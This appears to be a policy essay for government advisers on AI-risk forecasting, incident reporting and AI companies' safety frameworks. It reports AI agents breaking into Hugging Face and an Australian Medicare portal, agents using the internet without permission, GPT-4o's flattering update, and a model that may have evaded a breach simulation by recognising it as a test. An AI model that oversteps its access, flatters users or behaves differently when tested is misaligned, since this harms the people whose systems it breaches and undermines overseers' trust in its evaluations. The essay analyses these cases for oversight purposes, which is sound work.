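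Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings but then had second thoughts for two reasons. First, a company gives its researchers more computing power for experiments as they become more productive, and METR did not rule out that this extra computing power caused the acceleration. Second, faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon master fields where data are harder to collect. People who expect slower change usually disagree on this point, and METR's report has no bearing on it. The second objection weakens the forecast for AI that beats experts at everything, but not the one for AI researchers in 2027.

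Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of the people who changed their minds in November were catching up with earlier evidence. The companies had already described their internal pace, so METR's report should not have been that surprising. If so, the revision was large partly because forecasters had given too little weight to that evidence, which would not be a reason to reject the new forecast. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of AI replacing the best researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

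Forecasters outside this circle gave far later dates in the spring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals at all mainly non-physical jobs in 2050, assuming it happens this century. That milestone is easier than beating top experts, yet the date is more than 20 years later. An adviser should show a minister both forecasts, because their average would describe a future that almost nobody expects. The adviser should also count all forecasts that rely on METR's report as a single piece of evidence.

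### Saying in advance what a result would mean

Nobody can say whether these forecasters updated by the right amount, because none of them is known to have stated beforehand how a report like METR's would change their estimates. Forecasters can state this in advance with conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one thing if another turns out to be true.

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute then described 13 capabilities that AI might develop and asked for a new estimate assuming each one. One was matching a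 top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting problems about laboratory experiments. The median expert estimate rose to 1.5% under that assumption.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. By the experts' own account, their estimate should have risen fivefold.

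A conditional forecast makes a test result hard for an expert to dismiss later, because it records what they thought of the test as well as their prior. An expert who says a pass would move them from 0.3% to 1.5% is treating that result as about five times as likely in a world where the epidemic happens as in one where it doesn't. If a model then passes and they stay at 0.3%, they have not updated as they said they would.

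The 0.3% and 1.5% forecasts also have to be consistent with each other. If an expert thought AI had a 10% chance of passing by early 2026, that possibility would contribute 0.15 percentage points of risk (10% of 1.5%). The other 0.15 points would have to come from the 90% chance that AI doesn't pass, which implies a risk of about 0.17% in that case. An expert who gave a 30% chance of passing would be contradicting themselves, because that possibility would contribute 0.45 points, more than the total of 0.3%.

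The institute published no second set of answers from these participants, so it is unknown whether they kept their word. By the time of the later survey by Parry and colleagues, o3 had passed the test, but the median forecast for a similar event in 2028 was still 0.3%. This is a hint that the participants may not have, but the respondents were not necessarily the same people, and some may not have heard about o3. They may also have expected safeguards to reduce the risk. In a related scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts in the first study thought protections on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

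Experts also had a reasonable argument for changing their estimates less than they had said they would. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that such tests don't measure the physical obstacles to making a weapon, so they are not strong evidence that AI lets amateurs make one. But an expert who believed this in early 2025 should have given a conditional estimate well below 1.5%.

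Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues showed 65 of the 77 participants the results of the laboratory trial and asked them to estimate the risk again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A fall makes sense, since AI had helped less in the trial than most of them expected. But six of the 15 people who had predicted the trial best also lowered their estimates, the same proportion as in the whole group, although they had the least reason to change them. Fifteen is a small group, and other news during those three months may have affected everyone's estimates. Participants also saw one another's forecasts, which probably helped to narrow the range of answers.

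A ministry could easily copy this design. Before a major evaluation, each adviser would write down their current estimate and what it would be if the model passed or failed. AI systems could soon supply outside estimates for comparison. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters. Those forecasts were mostly unconditional, however, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the things AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do.

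### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Estimates of extinction from AI rest on personal judgment because there are no past cases and no comparable theory. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't establish skill at judging very rare events.

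This last problem is serious for the biological forecasts. If the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 97%, and if the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Waiting a decade would barely distinguish the two forecasts, although one is five times the other.

The usual reply is that a government's decision implies a probability even if the government refuses to state one. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion a year and would halve the risk of an epidemic that would do $1 trillion in damage. The rule pays for itself if the yearly risk is above 0.2%. A minister who rejects it on cost grounds is acting as if the risk were lower, and would do better to state that assumption so others can challenge it.

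This reply shows that the minister needs to know whether the risk is above or below 0.2%, but not that forecasters can tell. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, so the forecasts can't settle the matter. They are far more useful for rules that cost much more or much less. A $10 billion rule would be justified only if the risk were above 2%, and most forecasters would reject it. A $20 million rule would be justified if the risk were above 0.004%, and most would accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, and forecasts given with an honest range help to identify such policies.

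### Numbers or words

Some advisers avoid numbers because they fear that "30%" will sound more scientific than it is. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear by giving national security professionals hypothetical decisions about risky actions, with the chances stated in numbers for some participants and in words for others. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the risky action and more willing to gather further information, the opposite of what critics had predicted.

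Participants who estimated probabilities themselves were more overconfident when they used numbers than when they used words, especially those with the worst judgment. A brief should still give the reader a number, but the adviser writing it should get that number from several forecasters, or at least check their own past accuracy first.

The experiments weren't about AI. In decisions about AI, it is often unclear which option is the risky one, because releasing a model may be dangerous and so may falling behind a rival. Numbers may therefore make a minister more cautious without showing which option is the cautious one. They do at least prevent the kind of exaggeration heard at the launch of the survey of national security experts.

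### A forecast for a minister

This example uses the figures from Parry and colleagues:

> We estimate a 0.2% chance (1 in 500) that people will cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. This includes accidental and deliberate outbreaks, with or without AI. The estimate is the median of 65 forecasters' answers. In an earlier survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%; the range has narrowed since. Nobody has a proven record of forecasting events this rare. On related questions, AI matched virologists on a written test sooner than forecasters expected, but helped novices in a laboratory less than they expected. Experts disagree mainly about whether a lack of practical skill would stop a novice who had AI's help. A new laboratory trial could change our estimate. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it,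 the forecasters say they would roughly double their estimates of the risk. If half succeeded with AI, they would roughly quadruple them.

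## Reporting incidents

An incident report describes something that has already happened, so an official who would ignore a forecast 0.2% risk may act on a single breach. An incident has a sequence of events, a company to blame and sometimes a victim, and a reader can follow it without statistics. That makes it persuasive even when nobody knows how often similar systems ran without trouble.

### Stories and expert information

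Schiff and Schiff ran an experiment to compare how well stories and facts engage US state legislators. They sent each of about 7,300 legislative offices one of six e-mails, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some e-mails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition software. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank that sent the e-mails.

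The stories raised engagement by 30% over the control group, and the expert information did just as well. This is a relative increase, so if 10 of every 100 control offices had engaged, 13 of every 100 offices sent a story would have. Offices in states that had not passed an AI law engaged more with both kinds of message. The result gives advisers no reason to leave facts out of a brief to keep legislators reading.

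There is weaker evidence, from the public, that an incident changes beliefs. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held before and after the full story of the Hugging Face breach came out. In July, the script included warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, an account of the breach replaced the warnings, and participants no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as implausible. However, the breach may not explain the whole change, because the August script also differed in other ways, such as including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction.

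Participants may also have changed their views more than the breach justified. It is good evidence that agents can get out of a test, but much weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Engagious had already found in July that people supported its six proposed policies whether or not they feared catastrophe.

### When nothing terrible happens

Many AI incidents end without serious harm, and people tend to treat a lucky escape as a success. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants to assess a manager who had skipped checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but some participants read that the mission went well, some that it survived a fault only by luck, and others that it failed. Those who read about the lucky escape judged the manager about as favourably as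 those who read about the success.

In a second experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but only one group also read about earlier near-misses, and that group was more willing to take the risk. A safe outcome can be evidence of safety when nobody knows the odds, but these participants had already been given the odds.

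Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's controls on its test agents are weak. With weak controls, an agent would get out in 30% of large tests, and with sound controls in 1%. If the official learns that an agent got out in one of these tests, the estimate should rise to 77%. If damage after an escape depends only on luck, learning that the agent did none should leave the estimate at 77%, and an official who returns to 10% is ignoring the evidence from the escape.

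The wording of a report can make this mistake less likely. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The hazards studied included hurricanes and oil drilling, and nobody appears to have repeated the work with AI incidents.

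OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission. We can't fairly judge the decision to continue without knowing how many similar alerts the staff had correctly dismissed, even though it looks bad now.

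### What turns an event into a law

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland calls some disasters "focusing events". These are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or suggest that worse is possible, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. They push a subject up the political agenda, but whether a law follows depends largely on whether organised groups take up the cause and have a proposal ready.

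Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. It used much of its work from those years in the Oil Pollution Act, which became law in August 1990.

By 2026, several governments had already written reporting rules for AI, so proposals were ready, and there were campaigners to promote them. But AI incidents often fail Birkland's last condition, because a company may know about an incident for weeks before anyone else does, which gives it some control over when the public finds out.

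### What came out in 2026, and when

When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, OpenAI did not yet know that its own evaluation was responsible. It found out only after contacting Hugging Face about a finding from its own investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and published a full technical report on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot". METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, published the results of their own investigation the same day.

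The Australian case came out much more slowly. An OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of e-mails and texts that the government gave parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
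|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of the breach | 92 |

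A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened only the 29 days between 12 August and 10 September. Shortening the 54 days before that would have required faster detection. The government then lost another nine days, partly because OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI wrote in the e-mail that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information.

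OpenAI was by then publishing other cases. It released six on 16 September, the first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). It released four more in mid-October, bringing the total to 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of those four "critical" but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

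Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June. An official who counted them by date of publication would see a surge in the autumn, when OpenAI was mainly reporting what it had found by looking back. Counting them by date of occurrence would suggest that the problem had eased since June, but that could also be wrong because later cases may not have been found yet. A long list also doesn't show that OpenAI's agents behave worse than those of a company that has published nothing, since that company may not have looked for incidents.

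### Did the warnings move governments?

In his 2022 essay *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares argued that if governments couldn't agree to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even after a pandemic that killed millions, they would not manage the harder task of coordinating on AI. But most of the foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations named a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change.

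Australia responded most strongly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, about the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026). The government also ordered a rapid review. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and promised a regulator with the power to penalise AI companies, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has not published the review.

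The Australian review's recommendations do not yet bind any company. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

The breach probably changed what the government wanted to regulate. Before ministers knew about it, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* set out plans to make AI work better for Australians, including young people. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* lists a duty of care for digital services, privacy reform and safety at work among them. The November proposals added rapid notification of incidents, independent checks on models and possible criminal penalties. The government might have proposed some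 of this anyway, but the timing and subject of the proposals both suggest that the breach prompted them.

The European Commission already had a law it could use, but by early December its inquiries into the OpenAI and Anthropic hacks had not led to any penalty or new rule.

In the US, the measures that might look like responses to the breaches came too early to have been prompted by them. Illinois adopted its AI safety law 15 days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, and California's law was already in force. The federal directive that cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models dates from June. No new federal duty to report AI incidents appears to have followed by early December, even though the state laws probably don't cover either breach.

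The incidents quickly produced statements and investigations, but no binding rules in the first five months. That isn't long enough to settle the argument, given that the Oil Pollution Act took 17 months even though a proposal already existed. Soares also predicted that governments would fail to coordinate on the largest dangers, and one country's reporting law wouldn't refute that. The end of 2027 would be a fairer test. If by then Australia's bill has failed or lost its reporting duty, and the Commission has closed its inquiries without requiring anything, the pessimists will have a much stronger case.

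The response to the Medicare breach counts against the strongest pessimism, because Albanese promised a new regulator even though he called the breach's direct effects "minor". The Hugging Face breach was a far larger intrusion, but Australia's government acted when the target was its own website and a company had kept it waiting. Officials may therefore respond more to who was affected, and how the company treated them, than to how much danger an incident revealed.

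### Rules that fit only the last incident

A government can also respond too narrowly. In 2001, a man tried to blow up a transatlantic flight with explosives hidden in his shoes. From 2006 to 2025, most passengers at US airports had to take their shoes off, which did little to stop explosives hidden anywhere else.

In the two best-known AI breaches of 2026, a company's internal agents entered somebody else's computers. A rule modelled on these breaches might require companies to isolate such agents more strictly and warn victims faster. It would help with the next such case, but not if a released model helped someone make a biological weapon.

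Australia's proposals are broader. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists six duties under consideration, including managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluation and publishing safety frameworks. The reporting recommendation covers "misaligned behaviour" as well as hacking. The proposed laws may still not cover the June breach that prompted them. When a reporter asked whether the breach would have broken them, Albanese gave no direct answer.

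Two of the recommendations are also in tension. One would create a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, and the other would protect companies that promptly report incidents and near-misses. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a company that expects to be prosecuted for what it finds has a reason to search less. The protection would need to cover honest reporting without excusing the carelessness that led to the incident.

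Drafters could check a bill against OpenAI's 19 cases and a few harms that haven't happened yet, such as an AI helping someone make a biological weapon. They would ask whether the bill would prevent each one, bring it to light sooner or do nothing. If the bill works only for Medicare, it is too narrow.

### What to put in an incident report

A useful report answers five questions. The entries below describe an invented incident.

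| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened? | On 3 March, an agent testing billing software entered a supplier's system without permission and read 200 invoices. We noticed on 5 March and told the supplier that day. |
| What prevented worse? | Luck. The agent ran out of time. None of our safeguards would have stopped it from changing the invoices. |
| How often did the system run without incident? | We searched all 12,000 runs since January in which agents had similar access, and found one other case. Our search finds about 80% of the cases we plant to test it. |
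| Could it happen again? | Yes. We have removed this access from billing tests, but two other teams still use it. |
| What remains unknown? | Whether the agent copied the invoices. The supplier's logs cover only part of the period. We will report again by 1 April. |

The second answer guards against the error that Dillon and Tinsley found. If a safeguard had stopped the agent, the incident would be partly good news about that safeguard. The reader couldn't tell whether one had from "No customers were affected", which would be true either way.

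The third answer lets a reader estimate how often such incidents happen. Two known cases in 12,000 runs is 1 in 6,000, or about 1 in 4,800 after allowing for cases the search misses. With only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 1,300. At 1 in 1,300, which may sound rare, a company that does 10,000 such runs a day would have seven or eight incidents daily.

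An incident rate can be misleading if it counts runs in which the incident could not have happened. OpenAI's search that found the Medicare breach covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Even if that meant only two billion, the 19 published cases would be about 1 in 100 million runs. But if only 200,000 of those runs gave the agent a chance to reach an outside system, the rate among them would be about 1 in 10,000. The true rate could be higher still, because the 19 published cases may not be all that occurred.

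The fourth answer should cover other teams and other companies, since a fix in one place doesn't remove the danger elsewhere. This answer also gives officials something to act on. In the example, a regulator could ask when the two remaining teams will lose that access.

The last answer has to distinguish "we found no evidence" from "it did not happen". Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't mean that no data left the system. The public account of that breach also changed as investigators learned more. Each version of a report should therefore be dated and list the records investigators searched and any earlier statements that turned out to be wrong.

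## Fixing in advance what a test result will trigger at an AI company

The head of an AI company has a conflict of interest in judging its test results, because the company commissions the tests and loses revenue if the results are bad. Clearer reporting can't fix this, because a leader who dislikes a result can nearly always find something artificial about the test.

AI companies use safety frameworks to try to decide how they will respond to a test result before anyone knows what it is. Anthropic first published its framework in September 2023 and calls the idea behind it an "if-then" commitment (Anthropic, 2026). If a model exceeds a stated level of ability, the company must introduce stricter safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

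### What an advance rule can and can't do

A complete rule specifies a capability threshold, the test for it and the response. Like recording an opinion of a test before seeing the result, setting this rule in advance should counter motivated reasoning. It should also counter asymmetric optimism, since the response doesn't depend on how much the result changes the leader's mind. Naming the tests makes it harder for the company to run only those the model is likely to pass.

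An advance rule won't correct variance neglect unless it covers unclear results. In the earlier example, the model still had a 4.5% chance of having a dangerous ability after a clean test. A company that adds safeguards only after a positive test would release that model without them. If its rule instead required safeguards unless the chance was below 1%, the company would add them, and would need about three independent clean tests before it could leave them out.

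A rule also fails if its threshold is so vague that the company can always deny crossing it, or if the company rewrites the rule when it is about to apply. Both problems appear in the companies' own records.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the mistake frankly.

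OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none of its release tests measured flattery. The update scored well on the tests OpenAI ran, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the strength of the users' reaction.

The users' approval was poor evidence on this question, because people tend to like flattery. To take an invented example, suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the update was too flattering, and that users approve of 90% of flattering updates and 70% of sound ones. Their approval should have raised that chance to 12.5%, so a favourable result can be slight evidence of a problem. If, in the same example, testers have doubts about half of flattering updates and a tenth of sound ones, their doubts should then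 have raised the chance to 42%.

We can't tell whether OpenAI's leaders misread the user data or gave it too much weight because popular models make money. They clearly responded to evidence once the release had failed in public, when OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even if user trials look good. But OpenAI set no threshold, so the next team will still have to decide how much doubt is enough to block a launch.

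### Opus 4 and Mythos

Anthropic's rule worked better in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, if a model crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons such as biological ones, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below that threshold. Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on the relevant tests, so Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

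Anthropic therefore released the model with filters that block dangerous biological and chemical advice, and with more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which makes a file as large as a model slow to steal. The rule triggered these protections because it covered unclear results, whereas a rule that required proof of danger would have triggered nothing. But the rule was also fairly easy to follow, since the filters needed only a moderate amount of extra computing and Anthropic could still release the model.

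Just over a week before that release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal the model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of retreating as the standard came into force. Anthropic argued that large-scale misuse was more likely to come from users who got around the filters than from a stolen model. This argument is reasonable, but it was not new that month, so the approaching deadline explains the timing better than evidence does.

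In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, the model that took over AISI's simulated network, though no threshold appears to have required this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for hacking. Its changelog mentions no hacking threshold since a complete rewrite in February. A revision that took effect on 2 April clarified that the company could hold a model back when the policy didn't require it.

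The limits were most likely a response to new evidence about the model's abilities. They probably cost Anthropic some sales, although they also advertised how powerful the model was. Leaders can evidently act on a worrying result without a rule set in advance, but outsiders then can't predict when they will act or what would end the restriction.

### Why Anthropic dropped its main promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced it. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do from the stricter measures it thinks the whole industry should take.

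Anthropic explained the rewrite partly by saying that tests no longer gave clear results. It wrote that its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a laboratory trial, but those results were also unclear, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling it out took more subjective judgment than it would like.

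This is a real lesson about tests, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop the promise. The company could have kept treating unclear results as if the model had crossed the threshold, as it did with Opus 4. Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for more capable models. The research organisation RAND, for example, described the highest level of security against state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

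These are all reasons why keeping the promise would hurt Anthropic more or achieve less. None is evidence that the models were less dangerous than Anthropic had thought, so incentives explain the change better than safety evidence does. The change could still be right, because whether a pause by one company makes the world safer depends on how its competitors would respond. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that a pause would do no good.

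The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in some cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. It must also delay if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. But it has not promised to delay if even one close competitor lacks strong safeguards, or if it can't tell whether they all have them. With rivals such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic is probably in this last situation most of the time.

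In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to publicly grade itself on a list of safety goals. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is some evidence that goals without penalties can work, though Anthropic chose a goal it considered achievable and judged the result itself.

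In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that people had made important decisions based on the old promises. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They think it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to retain commitments it won't follow, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

### The threshold for automated research

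One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point at which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress becomes self-reinforcing. Anthropic reworded it twice between April and July 2026. Some readers thought the February version meant doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress.

Doubling the rate of AI progress is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, which wouldn't necessarily double progress because research has other inputs. In Anthropic's example, available computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of these gains in one year, for an 81-fold gain.

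On 8 July, Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's separate study of Anthropic's pace that the company appeared to have crossed it.

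The available measurements can't settle whether the threshold has been crossed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the pace has doubled, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The threshold is also twice the earlier rate, so there is about an even chance that the true figure lies above it. A company could therefore deny crossing the threshold without misreporting anything.

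Anthropic did the opposite. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company first warned investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it told them it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet it. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. But Anthropic had an incentive to disclose, since investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so the announcement isn't strong evidence of candour.

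Crossing the threshold now triggers less than its description might suggest. If a report on such models leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would consider important, Anthropic must have outsiders review the full version. Apart from that, it must delay development only in the two competitive situations described above. The chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether the risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that competitors already create.

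The value of an outside review depends on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or remove any part of the text. Anthropic did neither, but a few weeks later it heavily redacted METR's study of research speed. Anthropic's current policy lets formal reviewers publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information, but confidential information was what Anthropic removed from that study.

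### When it is sound to change the rule

A company that never changed its rules would be ignoring evidence too. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, its models mainly answered questions in a chat window, but by 2026 they could carry out long tasks on a computer. If a test turns out to detect a danger only 20% of the time instead of the expected 60%, the company should replace the test.

How to judge a revision depends on whether the company learned something about the danger or the test, and on whether its changes go in both directions. The last column below contains a judgment on each of five revisions.

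| Date | What Anthropic changed | Reason it gave | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests due every six months instead of three | Frequent deadlines left too little time to improve the tests | Evidence from a year of testing, though Anthropic had also just missed a deadline by three days |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Getting around filters is a likelier route to misuse than theft | Probably incentives, as the standard was about to apply |
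| February 2026 | No promise to hold back models whatever competitors do | Unclear tests, slow governments, safeguards that one company can't achieve | Mostly incentives, with some learning about tests |
| April 2026 | Trust can demand outside review of risk reports | None in the changelog | Not commercial self-interest, since it tightened the rule |
| July 2026 | Steady progress doesn't cross the research threshold | The threshold is for runaway self-improvement | Unclear: Anthropic fixed a real ambiguity, but in the looser direction and as its models came close |

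Anthropic deserves credit for publishing each change with a log, which is why outsiders can make these judgments at all. But it loosened its rules more than once as they were about to apply, and a company that can do that hasn't really committed itself in advance. A stronger rule might look like this invented example:

> We will release the model without extra safeguards only if three independent tests find nothing and each test is known to detect this ability at least 60% of the time. We will treat an unclear result as positive. If any test is positive, we will add the safeguards listed in Annex A before release. An outside reviewer will decide whether the tests met this standard. We may loosen this rule at any time, but only for models whose training starts after the change.

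The last sentence lets the company learn but still requires it to act on the result it has just received. The drawback is that a mistaken rule would bind the company for one more model.

### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades dangerous abilities as High or Critical. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company's models went from scoring 27% on one set of hacking challenges in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI began planning as though every new model could reach High for hacking, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as having reached that level.

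A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

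OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for writing attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI used the same definition of Critical on both dates, so it didn't move the threshold to avoid the result. It had fixed its response less firmly in advance. The framework calls for stronger safeguards at the Critical level, but OpenAI was still working out its new security requirements in August, after seeing the early results. Twenty-five days after its first warning, it announced that the safeguards were good enough for release.

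The evidence it gave was encouraging but incomplete. In a test of attempts to trick models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in 12. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, the previous model tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra may have been better behaved or just better at recognising a simulation.

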